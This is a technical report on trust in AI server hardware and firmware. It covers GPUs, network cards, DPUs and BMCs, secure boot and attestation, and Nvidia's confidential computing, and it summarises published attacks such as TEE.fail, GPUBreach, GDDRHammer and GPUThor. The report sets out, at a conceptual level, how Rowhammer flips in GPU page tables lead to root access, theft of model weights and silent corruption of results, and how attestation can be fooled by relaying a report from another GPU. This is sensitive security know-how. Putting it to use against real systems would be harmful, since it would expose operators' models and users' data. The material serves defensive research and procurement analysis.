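# Trust in AI accelerators, network cards and their firmware: supply-chain risk and buyer leverage

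## The processors inside a server's cards, and what it means to trust them

An AI server is a computer that trains or runs artificial intelligence models. Its central processors (CPUs) direct the work, but accelerators do most of the arithmetic. An accelerator is a chip for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a TPU from Google. Network interface cards (NICs) link the server to other servers, switch chips link the accelerators to one another, and a small computer on the motherboard lets an administrator manage the machine remotely. All of these parts contain their own processors, which run software from the part's maker. The server's owner usually cannot read or replace that software.

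Faults in a card's processor are still the owner's problem. The processor can often read the data that passes through the card, and sometimes data in the rest of the machine too. Supply-chain risk here means the chance that a buyer is harmed through the hardware it buys or the updates it installs. The buyer's options for dealing with that risk depend partly on its leverage, meaning its ability to obtain terms such as an audit or a faster fix because it can credibly refuse a deal or buy elsewhere. Few companies make these chips, so buyers have little leverage.

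### The trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base, or TCB, is in practical terms everything whose failure would break the system's security. The US standards institute NIST defines it more formally in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", covering hardware, firmware and software. A trusted component need not be a secure one, as TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)* points out. "Trusted" means only that the system depends on the component, whether or not anyone has good reason to be confident in it.

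On a server that has to keep a customer's records secret, the TCB includes the CPUs, their firmware and the operating system. It also includes the network card if the software sends the records out unencrypted, because the card can then copy them. If the software encrypts the records first, the card can still lose or delay them but cannot read them, so it is outside the TCB for the purpose of secrecy. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that shield a customer's virtual machine from whoever operates the server, relies on this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the virtual machine encrypts its data in private memory and then copies the result to a staging buffer, which is all that the network card or disk can read.

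Encryption can protect data on its way to a GPU, but it cannot take the GPU out of the trusted computing base (TCB). The GPU has to compute on the data, so, as Gu and colleagues note, code and data must be in plaintext in its memory while it works.

### Firmware, direct memory access and the IOMMU

Firmware is software that a device runs on its own processors to control its hardware. According to NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), owners may update it rarely or never during a device's life. Some devices store all their firmware in a chip on the card, while others receive part of it from the server each time they start. For example, Nvidia's documentation for version 550.78 of its Linux driver lists files that the driver loads onto the GPU System Processor, a processor inside the GPU that initialises and manages it. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has at least two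 more small processors with security duties. Their firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what each one does by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip and comparing them with Nvidia's patents.

Most cards connect to the CPU through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link for peripherals. The CPU sets up a transfer by writing to registers on the card. The card then reads or writes the server's main memory without the CPU and sends an interrupt when it has finished. This is direct memory access (DMA), which every fast card needs. But as *Thunderhammer* (2025) explains, a malicious or compromised card can potentially reach all of physical memory, even if the driver meant it to use one small region. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page calls DMA "by far the most critical aspect for maintaining a secure environment". *DICE* (2020) describes an attack tool named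 PCILeech that used DMA to take full control of a victim's computer.

The defence is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a piece of hardware between the cards and the memory. The operating system gives each device a table of the memory pages it may use. The IOMMU looks up every address the device sends and blocks any that is not in the table. This adds a lookup to each memory access, which *User Space Network Drivers* (2019) notes is hardware-accelerated. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that a GPU under an attacker's control can reach all of the CPU's memory when there is no IOMMU, but only the driver memory that the operating system has assigned to the GPU when there is one.

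An attacker can still exploit the memory that the IOMMU lets a device reach. A driver has to share some buffers with its device and read what the device puts there. The IOMMU checks where the device writes, but not whether the contents are safe for the driver to process. *DICE* reports that Thunderclap showed DMA attacks remain possible with an IOMMU on, and that PeriScope identified a way for a compromised Wi-Fi chip to attack kernel drivers with malicious input. The IOMMU also does not always isolate devices from each other. The Linux kernel documentation gives the example of a bridge that redirects traffic between devices before it reaches the IOMMU. Linux therefore assigns devices in groups that the hardware can isolate from everything else. Linux also has a mode for running without an IOMMU, and the developers included "unsafe" in the setting's name.

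### Virtual functions, DPUs and BMCs

Cloud providers often divide one server among several customers, each with a virtual machine. Passing every packet through the provider's software would be slow, so a standard called SR-IOV lets a card present itself as many smaller cards, called virtual functions. The provider can give one directly to each virtual machine. GPUs can use the standard too, and AMD says in *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* (2025) that it was the first GPU vendor to support it. The IOMMU confines each virtual function to the memory of the right virtual machine, but it does not separate the programs inside that machine, as *CAPIO* (2025) notes of one recent design. Nor does it protect data within the card, where the card's own silicon and firmware keep customers' data apart, so every customer depends on that firmware.

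A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own CPU cores and operating system, which runs networking, storage and security functions for the server. Nvidia's BlueField-3 has up to 16 Arm cores and 32 GB of memory, enough for a modest server. According to Nvidia's *Modes of Operation*, those cores control the network hardware when the card is in DPU mode. At start-up the card blocks the server's network access until software on the Arm cores has loaded its rules. After that, the Arm cores can inspect the first packet of each new connection and let the rest take a faster path through the card's built-in switch. A stricter variant, zero-trust mode, also stops the server's administrator from changing the card's firmware. The arrangement appeals to cloud operators because a customer who takes over the whole server still has no control over the card. But it also requires trusting whoever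 controls the DPU, since they decide what the server sends and receives. An owner who does not want this can put a BlueField-3 into NIC mode, in which the Arm cores are inactive and the card behaves as an ordinary network adapter.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer in the server that gives administrators the same control remotely as they would have in person. It runs separately from the operating system and, as CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, notes, works even when the server is shut down. NSA (2023), announcing BMC guidance it wrote with CISA, said an intruder could use the BMC to switch off security features such as secure boot, manipulate data on any attached storage, or spread implants across a network.

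### What a signature and a measurement show

Secure boot is one of two mechanisms that give an owner some control over which firmware runs. When the device starts, a root of trust, usually fixed in the silicon, checks the first piece of firmware before it runs. That piece then checks the second, and so on. To make these checks possible, the vendor computes a cryptographic hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware does, and signs it with a private key. The device checks the signature with the matching public key. If a signature fails, the device stops booting or loads a recovery copy.

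Attestation lets another party check which firmware a device has loaded. As the device starts, it records a hash, called a measurement, of each piece of firmware it loads. It then signs a report of its identity and measurements with a key that only it holds. The report usually includes a random number from the requester, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The requester checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the vendor's published measurements of genuine firmware.

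According to a TechTarget article on firmware resiliency, parts from different makers may each need their own root of trust and chain of trust. In the update process the article describes, the maker vouches for new firmware and the owner authorises its installation, so the owner can decline an update but cannot write one.

A valid signature shows who approved the code and a matching measurement shows which code is running, but neither shows that the code is free of flaws. Vendors' own release notes show this. Nvidia's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, for one of its eight-GPU servers, announces security updates for the firmware on the GPU tray. The day before the update, a server running the old firmware could have passed every check despite the vulnerabilities, because that firmware was also genuine.

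Nvidia's technical description of its newest rack, *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (2026), says that customers can compare their firmware with "known-good reference measurements supplied by NVIDIA". "Good" here means that Nvidia released it. The comparison can therefore detect firmware swapped by a thief, but it can't show that Nvidia's own firmware is trustworthy, because Nvidia supplies the reference.

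### The parts of an eight-GPU server

The DGX B300 is a convenient example because Nvidia sells it as a complete system and publishes a list of its firmware. Nvidia's introduction to the server lists two Intel CPUs, eight B300 GPUs, two NVSwitch chips, eight ConnectX-8 network cards for connecting to other servers, and two BlueField-3 DPUs for the storage and management networks.

It mentions one BMC, but there are probably four. The GPU tray has its own management controller, the HMC. Lenovo's *Compute tray firmware*, instructions for another server with Nvidia parts, lists the HMC's firmware under a name that includes "BMC". The BlueField-3 entries in Nvidia's *Firmware Compatible Products* also list an integrated BMC on each card.

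| Part | Number | Who writes the firmware | Who signs it | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 8 | Nvidia | Nvidia | Model weights and data, in plaintext, in its own memory; server memory that the IOMMU allows |
| ConnectX-8 NIC | 8 | Nvidia | Nvidia | Traffic to and from other servers; the GPUs, over a direct PCIe link |
| BlueField-3 DPU | 2 | Nvidia | Nvidia | Storage and management traffic; server memory that the IOMMU allows |
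| NVSwitch | 2 | Nvidia | Nvidia | Data that the GPUs send one another |
| BMC | 4 (1 for the server, 1 on the GPU tray, 1 on each DPU) | Nvidia supplies it | Nvidia | For the server's BMC: power, remote console, storage, firmware updates. For the others: the tray or card they manage |
| PCIe switch | 2 | Broadcom | Probably Broadcom | Traffic between the parts connected to it |

The column on signing partly assumes that device makers sign their firmware, as is normal in the industry, but there is direct evidence for some parts. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 checks Nvidia's signature on the main management firmware before starting it. In Nvidia's update guide for an earlier rack, the DGX GB200, the file names of the BMC and HMC packages contain "prod-signed". Nvidia is also at the top of the chain that determines what may start on the CPUs. In the DGX B200, a sister model, Nvidia's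 platform key signs the Microsoft key that governs which operating-system loaders are acceptable, according to Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*.

The table omits many components. Nvidia's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* gives versions for 21 kinds, including Micron drives, a slow Intel network port, several programmable logic chips, and Delta power supplies with three firmware versions each. Many of these matter little for secrecy, though a power supply can cause an outage. The server's BMC matters more than its size suggests, because the other parts can get new firmware through it. The guide describes how an administrator can send updates through the BMC's network port without involving the operating system.

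Buying a B300 server from a different maker changes the BMC and the motherboard, but not the parts that handle the model. A company such as Dell or HPE, known in the trade as an OEM, assembles other firms' components and passes on those firms' firmware fixes. Nvidia's *Appendix* on node configurations shows that in B300 servers from other makers, the eight GPUs and eight ConnectX-8 cards still come on one baseboard.

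Nvidia's current rack has a higher ratio of other devices to CPUs. Nvidia's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies 36 CPUs, 72 GPUs, 144 ConnectX-9 network cards, 18 BlueField-4 DPUs and nine NVLink switch units. Each switch unit holds four switch chips, so the rack has 270 devices besides the CPUs, or 7.5 per CPU, not counting BMCs. At least 27 BMCs seem likely, one for each of the 18 compute trays and one for each switch unit, if Nvidia has kept the layout of the previous generation, whose switch manual lists separate BMC firmware for the switches. This time the CPUs are also Nvidia's own. Nvidia presents the BlueField-4 as a "single, trusted control point" for provisioning and isolating the system. A single control point may well be easier to secure than a dozen scattered ones, but a failure there would affect everything it controls.

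### What an attacker would want

The most obvious target for an attacker is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. AMD's security architect Nathan Nadarajah names theft, reverse engineering and unauthorised modification of models as the dangers to guard against. A DGX B300 has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, and one of its network ports, at its full 800 gigabits per second, could send all of it out in about 23 seconds, although network monitoring should detect the transfer. User data is easier to steal undetected because a single prompt or medical record is small. An attacker might also prefer to alter results secretly. The switch chips in the Vera Rubin rack add up numbers from many GPUs as the data passes through, and a switch that returned slightly wrong sums could damage a model in training without crashing anything. Causing an outage takes the least skill, and confidential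 computing does not protect against it because, as Gu and colleagues note, whoever controls the server can deny service at will.

### Flaws, tampering and the vendor's own power

An attacker can get any of these things through an accidental flaw. A programmer makes a mistake, the vendor signs the firmware without noticing, and secure boot loads the flawed firmware on every machine. The fix is an update from the same vendor, so the buyer's safety depends on how quickly the vendor learns of the flaw and how quickly the OEM passes the update on.

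Tampering by a third party means that someone other than the vendor changes the hardware or code in a factory, in a warehouse, in transit or inside the vendor's own network. Signatures and measurements work best against this, because they catch firmware altered after signing. They fail if the intruder steals the signing key or changes the source code before the vendor signs it, and they may miss an extra chip on the board that the boot process doesn't measure.

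The vendor's own power over the device is harder to deal with, because the device accepts whatever the vendor signs and the vendor therefore needs no exploit. A government with authority over the vendor could order it to use that power or hand it over. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an idea of what is technically feasible, though it is about using chips to guarantee compliance with rules. It considers the processors on an AI chip especially promising for this because they have direct access to the chip's state and are hard to tamper with. It also finds network cards well placed to observe workloads that involve many accelerators, and a hidden function would benefit from the same access.

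In practice the three can be hard to tell apart. A researcher who finds an exploitable bug in a network card's firmware can show that it works, but can rarely tell from the code alone whether an engineer left it there by mistake, an intruder added it, or the vendor put it in on instruction. The vendor holds the evidence that could settle the matter, such as the history of the source code and the log of who signed what.

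## Nvidia's confidential computing: what a buyer can verify about a GPU

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode for customers who do not trust the server's operator. Nvidia introduced it with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The mode builds on confidential virtual machines (VMs), whose memory the CPU encrypts and keeps from the operator, and extends the same protection to the GPU. It needs a CPU that supports confidential VMs, a feature Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. The design treats the operator's administrators, its hypervisor (the software that runs the VMs), the BMC and the PCIe link as possible attackers, but not Nvidia. A customer can check the GPU before sending it any data, but nearly all the evidence for that check comes from Nvidia.

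### How an H100 starts

The first checks don't involve the server's CPU. When the H100 powers on, a small processor inside it, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), starts from code in read-only memory. Some boards also have a Microchip controller that independently checks the FSP's firmware.

The next pieces of firmware come from Nvidia's driver, which in confidential mode runs inside the customer's VM. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver waits until the FSP is ready, then sends it the address of a firmware image, the image's hash, a signature, and the public key for checking the signature. The FSP must also be able to recognise Nvidia's key, presumably from a fingerprint in the silicon, because otherwise anyone could sign an image and enclose a matching key. If the signature is valid, the FSP runs the image,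 a loader that copies the main management firmware into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it on the GPU System Processor (GSP). Because both images come with the driver, a cloud customer can probably update this part of the firmware without waiting for the provider.

The driver and the GSP also agree on a secret using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. Gu and colleagues, the IBM and Ohio State researchers who reconstructed much of this process, counted 44 keys that the two sides derive from it. Six are for traffic with the GSP, six are for traffic with another processor, SEC2, and 32 are for the eight copy engines, which move bulk data. The VM sends its data through an encrypted staging buffer, as it would for a disk or network card, but the GPU has the keys, so it fetches the data, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory. A counter that advances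 with every message stops an attacker from resending a recorded one.

In normal operation, software on the host can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks access to most of the registers and to the whole protected region of memory. The BMC also loses its access and can see only general information about the card's health, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney, 2023). The GPU also switches off its debugging port and its performance counters, because the counters could reveal something about what a customer is running.

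In Nvidia's patents, SEC2 does the security work specific to confidential mode: it sets up the protected memory, switches the mode on, produces the attestation report, checks the signatures on certain commands, and wipes memory that a customer has finished with. But speakers in a 2023 talk at Nvidia's own conference said the FSP sets up the mode and handles attestation. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved functions from one processor to the other over time, and point out that both are inside the trusted boundary anyway. Accounts of start-up also differ. The Linux kernel documentation describes no role for SEC2 in starting the GSP on Hopper or its successor, Blackwell, while Gu and colleagues concluded from the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. These differences don't change whom a customer has to trust, but an auditor would want to know which processor holds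 the keys.

### The attestation evidence and where it comes from

All these checks happen inside the GPU, where the customer cannot watch them. Attestation gives the customer a signed report of the results. A program called the verifier examines this report, and it normally runs inside the confidential VM or as an online service.

| Step | What happens | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
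| Identity key | Nvidia burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses during manufacture | Nvidia, which says it destroys every other copy |
| Certificates | The verifier collects a chain of five: root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation | Nvidia's root stands behind all five. The GPU supplies the last two and Nvidia's driver the others, but the verifier uses its own stored copy of the root |
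| Revocation | The verifier asks whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of the certificates | Nvidia's online service |
| Report | The GPU signs a report with 64 measurement records, its firmware and driver versions, and a random number | The GPU, running Nvidia's firmware. The random number comes from the customer's side |
| Reference values | The verifier downloads the expected measurements for those versions and checks the signature on them | Nvidia's online service |
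| Comparison | The verifier compares each measurement with the permitted values | Nvidia's verifier software or its remote attestation service |

The GPU signs the report with a separate attestation key rather than with the fused key. It derives the attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would produce a different attestation key. The GPU uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

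If everything matches, the customer can mark the GPU as ready, and the driver will not accept work until then. This safeguard is limited because users can also set the ready flag by hand, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025). In the mode's variant for software developers, the flag is on from the start, although a GPU in that state would fail attestation if anyone ran it.

Nvidia publishes the source code of its verification tools, so a customer can read the program that makes the comparison, but the inputs still come from Nvidia. Using another company's service does little to reduce this dependence. Intel's Trust Authority checks an Intel CPU's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, and it returns no result if that service is down. A customer can run the check without an internet connection but may then miss a recent revocation, as Nertney acknowledges.

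A customer who completes the process has good evidence that the chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU in confidential mode, running firmware that Nvidia released, but cannot independently inspect that firmware. If Nvidia published the source code and a way to build it, anyone could rebuild the image and check whether the hash matched. Nvidia has instead made its firmware harder to examine over the years. Nertney writes that the company encrypted the firmware of the T4, an earlier GPU, so that attackers could not easily search it for vulnerabilities. The encryption also keeps out researchers working for a buyer. Open designs such as Caliptra would let outsiders read at least the root of trust.

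### What the IBM and Ohio State researchers could test

Gu and colleagues tested as much of the system as they could reach. They attached one H100 from an eight-GPU server to a confidential VM on AMD processors. Part of Nvidia's driver is open source, so they added code to record the driver's messages to the GPU, and used names from Nvidia's developer kit to decode 1,588 types of command. CUDA, the software layer through which applications use the GPU, is closed source, so they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls, with a modified copy and watched which keys it used. They also inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator would.

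To test the firewall, they wrote a program that read the GPU's 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. About 333,000 addresses returned a non-zero value in normal mode and 1,042 did in confidential mode, so the firewall removed more than 99% of the readable values. Gu and colleagues say in their conference slides that confidential mode hides 99.78% of the control registers, which is the share of all reads that returned zero in that mode. That slightly overstates the firewall's effect, because most of the window returned nothing useful even with the mode off. Nvidia does not document what the remaining 1,042 values contain. The researchers asked Nvidia what they are and why the host needs them.

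They also identified six paths that data takes between the VM and the GPU, and found something exposed on five. The most serious weakness was in the queue that carries the driver's commands to the GSP. The driver encrypts the commands but leaves the queue's bookkeeping readable, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. An operator could use this to follow the driver's activity and sometimes guess the type of command. The operator might also make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers.

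The other exposures look smaller. Across 4,394 memory transfers between the CPU and the GSP, blocks of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than blocks of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could estimate sizes from timing. The path for reporting memory errors revealed little more than that an error had occurred. On the path for memory that the CPU and GPU share, an attacker could tamper with SEC2's command queue, though SEC2 should reject any command without a valid signature. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so when it finishes wiping memory it sends an unprotected signal, which the operator could alter. Gu and colleagues did not show that any of these gaps could be used to steal a customer's data.

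The sixth path, CUDA's, carries model weights, user data and the programs that run on the GPU. A buyer has the most to lose on this path, and it is also the largest gap in the best outside study of the system. The researchers saw CUDA obtain encryption keys from the driver and use them, but they could not assess the path because most of the work happens in closed software. They call their description of how CUDA protects each kind of data "reasoned speculation".

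The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team and recommended that it encrypt the bookkeeping data and make the timing less informative. Nvidia may already plan to do part of this. Recent drivers create a separate encryption key for memory wiping but don't yet use it.

### TEE.fail and physical attacks on memory

The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU, because the confidential VM holds the keys and usually checks the attestation report. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU side. They recorded the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory by placing a device between them, using equipment that cost under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The traffic is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. If the data has few possible values, an attacker can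 therefore build a dictionary to translate the encrypted values back (Intel, 2025). Two attacks published weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked on older DDR4 memory.

Using this method, the researchers recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement that a VM is confidential. The key works anywhere, so the attacker can extract it from their own server and use it to vouch for other machines.

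The researchers defeated the GPU's attestation without breaking the GPU. Nvidia's report identifies a GPU but does not bind it to a particular VM. An attacker can therefore show the customer a valid report from a different GPU, according to a press account, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The customer sees a CPU report with a valid signature and a genuine GPU report, while the work runs on an unprotected machine. Asking for a fresh random number in the report would not expose this, because the attacker can pass the number to the other GPU.

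The CPU makers declined to treat this as a flaw. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel said the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Nvidia's 2023 white paper also excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, but it lists the use of devices that tap PCIe and DDR memory among the basic attacks that should not be able to leak data. The paper relies on the CPU makers to protect the CPU's memory. Since they exclude this attack, none of the three companies takes responsibility for it in these documents.

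A company that owns its servers can keep attackers away from the memory by controlling access to the building, but it also has less need for confidential mode. A cloud customer must rely on the provider's physical security, even though the mode was meant to avoid trusting the provider. Confidential computing still protects that customer against a hacked hypervisor or an administrator working remotely, which are probably much more common problems than someone opening the server.

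### What Blackwell changes

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists GPU memory among the things the hardware encrypts, but it also states that Asad and Grunseid did not audit security and took the guarantee as given. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says that a firewall protects the memory and that the contents are not encrypted. Nvidia's release notes from August 2025 support Yin and Wang. The notes specify memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips are outside the GPU's package, but do not mention it for the B200, whose memory is inside the package. Data in a B200 or B300 is therefore most likely in plaintext behind the firewall, as on the H100. Reading it would mean opening the package and probing the memory,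 which would be difficult and could easily destroy the chip.

The links between GPUs changed more. On Hopper, a customer who needed several GPUs in one confidential VM had to take all eight in the server, along with the four switch chips between them. Nvidia left the traffic on those links unencrypted to keep them fast. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic in hardware, and Nvidia now supports up to eight of them in one confidential VM. A provider can also divide a server among customers. Yin and Wang ran two customers' VMs at once on a B300 server, and each could see only its own two GPUs.

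Tenants who share the switches have to trust the operator with them. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the switches, and Yin and Wang found that a tenant cannot verify the program or the routing tables it loads. The Hopper arrangement was better in this respect because the switches belonged to the customer's VM and Nvidia included their configuration in the attestation. Encryption on the links should limit what a misconfigured switch could expose.

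The slowdown from confidential computing on Blackwell varies a lot with the software. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports measured performance losses of 4 to 8% on the H100.

| GPU | Workload | Throughput lost in confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Running language models | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
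| B200 | Running language models, tuned software | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Running language models, standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 (eight) | Training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Running language models at a limited request rate | 1% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Running language models at full load, default settings | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |

Confidential mode hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from traffic between the VM and the GPU. Software that serves language models makes many small copies and is designed to run them during computation. In confidential mode the copies have to queue, and each needs a fixed set-up time, so one common kind of small copy took 44 times as long. Turning off one scheduling option recovered 57% of the lost throughput in one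 test. A rewritten loader cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to about 8. Training is harder to speed up because its slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption took 10 to 18% of the links' bandwidth.

Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, and both teams work for confidential-computing companies, Phala and Confidential.ai, though that gave them little reason to exaggerate the losses. A buyer can reasonably treat Nvidia's 98% as the result of careful tuning and plan for a larger loss until its own engineers have done that tuning.

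### Direct memory access and Vera Rubin

Nvidia plans to eventually remove the staging buffer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a standard called TDISP, under which the VM authenticates the GPU, then lets the GPU read and write its private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support TDISP. This scheme was not ready when Gu and colleagues checked Nvidia's driver version 590, which still used staging buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for the link encryption in February 2026.

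The change would let a compromised GPU directly access the VM's private memory. At present, it can reach only the memory that the VM shares with it. Attacks that start from the GPU, such as GPUBreach, could therefore do more damage.

In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises a single security domain for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, covering all the GPUs, the CPUs and the links between them. In the Hopper and Blackwell servers that these researchers tested, Intel or AMD supplies the evidence about the VM, and Nvidia supplies the evidence about the GPU. Vera Rubin uses Nvidia's own CPUs, so Nvidia will presumably supply both, and a stolen signing key or a mistake at Nvidia could then undermine the evidence for the whole rack.

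## GPUBreach: an attack on a driver that trusts its GPU

Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows so rapidly that charge leaks from neighboring rows, flipping bits in data the program has no permission to change.

Researchers have known about Rowhammer bit flips in CPU memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, first demonstrated them on a separate graphics card. It produced eight flips on one Nvidia GPU, enough to make an AI model less accurate. In April 2026 some of the same researchers published *GPUBreach*, which uses the same kind of flip to take control of the whole computer. The attacker needs only an account that can run ordinary programs on the GPU.

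### From a flipped bit to the kernel

A GPU uses page tables to translate a program's addresses into physical locations and to keep programs out of each other's data. Nvidia's GPUs store these tables in their own memory, where Rowhammer can flip bits in them. The researchers flipped a bit in an entry belonging to their own program, so that it pointed to another page table instead of ordinary data. The program could then rewrite its own permissions and read or change anything in GPU memory.

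Page tables can also point to the server's main memory. The IOMMU was on, so the GPU could reach only the buffers the driver had set aside for it. Some of these buffers carry messages to the driver from the GSP, the GPU's management processor. Normally only the GSP and the GPU's memory-management hardware write to them. But the IOMMU applies the same limits to every part of the GPU, so the attacking program could replace a genuine message before the driver read it.

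The driver then copied as much data as the forged message specified, without checking that the data would fit in the buffer, and overwrote the kernel data next to it. The researchers controlled what was written there and used that control to give their program root access, meaning full administrator rights.

The researchers found dozens of other places where the driver used a value from the GPU as a size, a loop limit or an array index without checking it. In one part of the code, Nvidia's programmers had written some checks, but only as debugging aids, which the released version leaves out. They apparently expected bad values to come from programming errors rather than attackers.

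### Why the GPU was in the host's TCB

GPUBreach compromised the host because the driver trusted the data in buffers that the GPU was allowed to write to. The IOMMU worked correctly, but the GPU never wrote outside those buffers, so there was nothing to block. Nobody had altered any firmware, so secure boot had nothing to detect. Attestation would not have helped either, because the GSP was running exactly the code that Nvidia had signed.

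A driver that acts on unchecked messages from the GPU puts the GPU in the trusted computing base for the whole machine, because the driver runs in the kernel, which can read everything. A compromised GPU could therefore expose a password or signing key that never leaves the CPU's memory, even when the IOMMU is on and should protect it.

The researchers recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted, as programmers already do with data from the internet. The driver would copy the data to a separate buffer and check it before use. This would protect the host, but other users' data on the GPU would still be exposed.

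An attacker who took over a GPU without Rowhammer, for example through malicious firmware signed with a stolen key, could presumably exploit the driver's trust in the same way. The attack on the driver also worked on two other GPUs, a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 data-centre card, although the researchers had to simulate the bit flips because neither card produced real ones.

### What the researchers did with the access

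The full attack ran on one card, an RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of memory, in a workstation running Ubuntu Linux. Hammering six banks, or sections, of the card's memory produced 34 bit flips, nine of them in useful positions. Once a usable flip had been found, taking over the GPU's memory took 17 seconds on average. The attack on the driver worked on versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It left the GPU needing a reset, but the operating system stayed up.

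*GPUBreach* describes three uses of the access to GPU memory:

| Target | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | Changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic | Five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% accuracy to about 0.1% |
| Encryption keys | Read private keys while Nvidia's cuPQC library was using them | Full key recovered in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges |
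| Model weights | Copied the weights of running language models, each with about 7 billion parameters | A complete copy in about 1.5 minutes, from which they could identify the model family |

The change to cuBLAS did not alter the weights, so a check on the weights would have found nothing wrong. Running times changed by less than 7%. The researchers call this attack stealthy, and its cause is hard to detect, but an accuracy of 0.1% would be easy to notice because it is no better than guessing among a thousand categories. A subtler change might be more dangerous because it would be harder to notice. Each key was in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, which helps explain the seemingly low recovery rate for keys.

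The conference's reviewers thought the attacks on models and keys added little, because anyone who can read and write all of a GPU's memory can obviously attack both. They were more concerned that the researchers had produced real bit flips on only one GPU. The attack also assumed that the attacker could learn certain kernel addresses by other means and that the card's error correction was off.

People who share a GPU through containers are the most exposed, because containers also share the host's kernel. A customer who rents a virtual machine with its own GPU would probably gain less from the attack, because the driver runs inside that virtual machine, which the customer already controls.

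### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two other teams published attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, at about the same time. Both also corrupt GPU page tables, but they need no flaw in the driver, only a server with its IOMMU off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, so these simpler attacks may threaten more machines than GPUBreach.

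The other teams also produced bit flips on other GPUs, which showed that the A6000 in Toronto was not an outlier. Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 GPUs for *GDDRHammer* and found nearly all of the A6000s vulnerable. By hammering the rows on both sides of the target, they got an average of 129 bit flips per memory bank, compared with two in GPUHammer. GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to Schneier on Security.

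### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

Nvidia's main advice after GPUHammer was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data that let the GPU detect and repair errors. ECC stopped all the attacks described so far, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that it does not stop all such attacks.

Earlier attacks made about half their accesses to the rows next to the target and the other half to decoy rows, which divert the memory chip's built-in defence. GPUThor concentrates its accesses on the rows next to the target and causes far more bit flips. With ECC off, it cut the time for a complete attack on an A6000, including the search for a usable flip, from about 22 hours to just over a minute.

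| Attack | Flips per bank on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Furthest result | Works with IOMMU on? | Works with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | Reduced model accuracy | Does not attack the host | No |
| GeForge | 2.2 | Root on the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Root on the host | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | All of the host's memory | No | No |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | Root on the host | Yes, with a triple flip | Yes |

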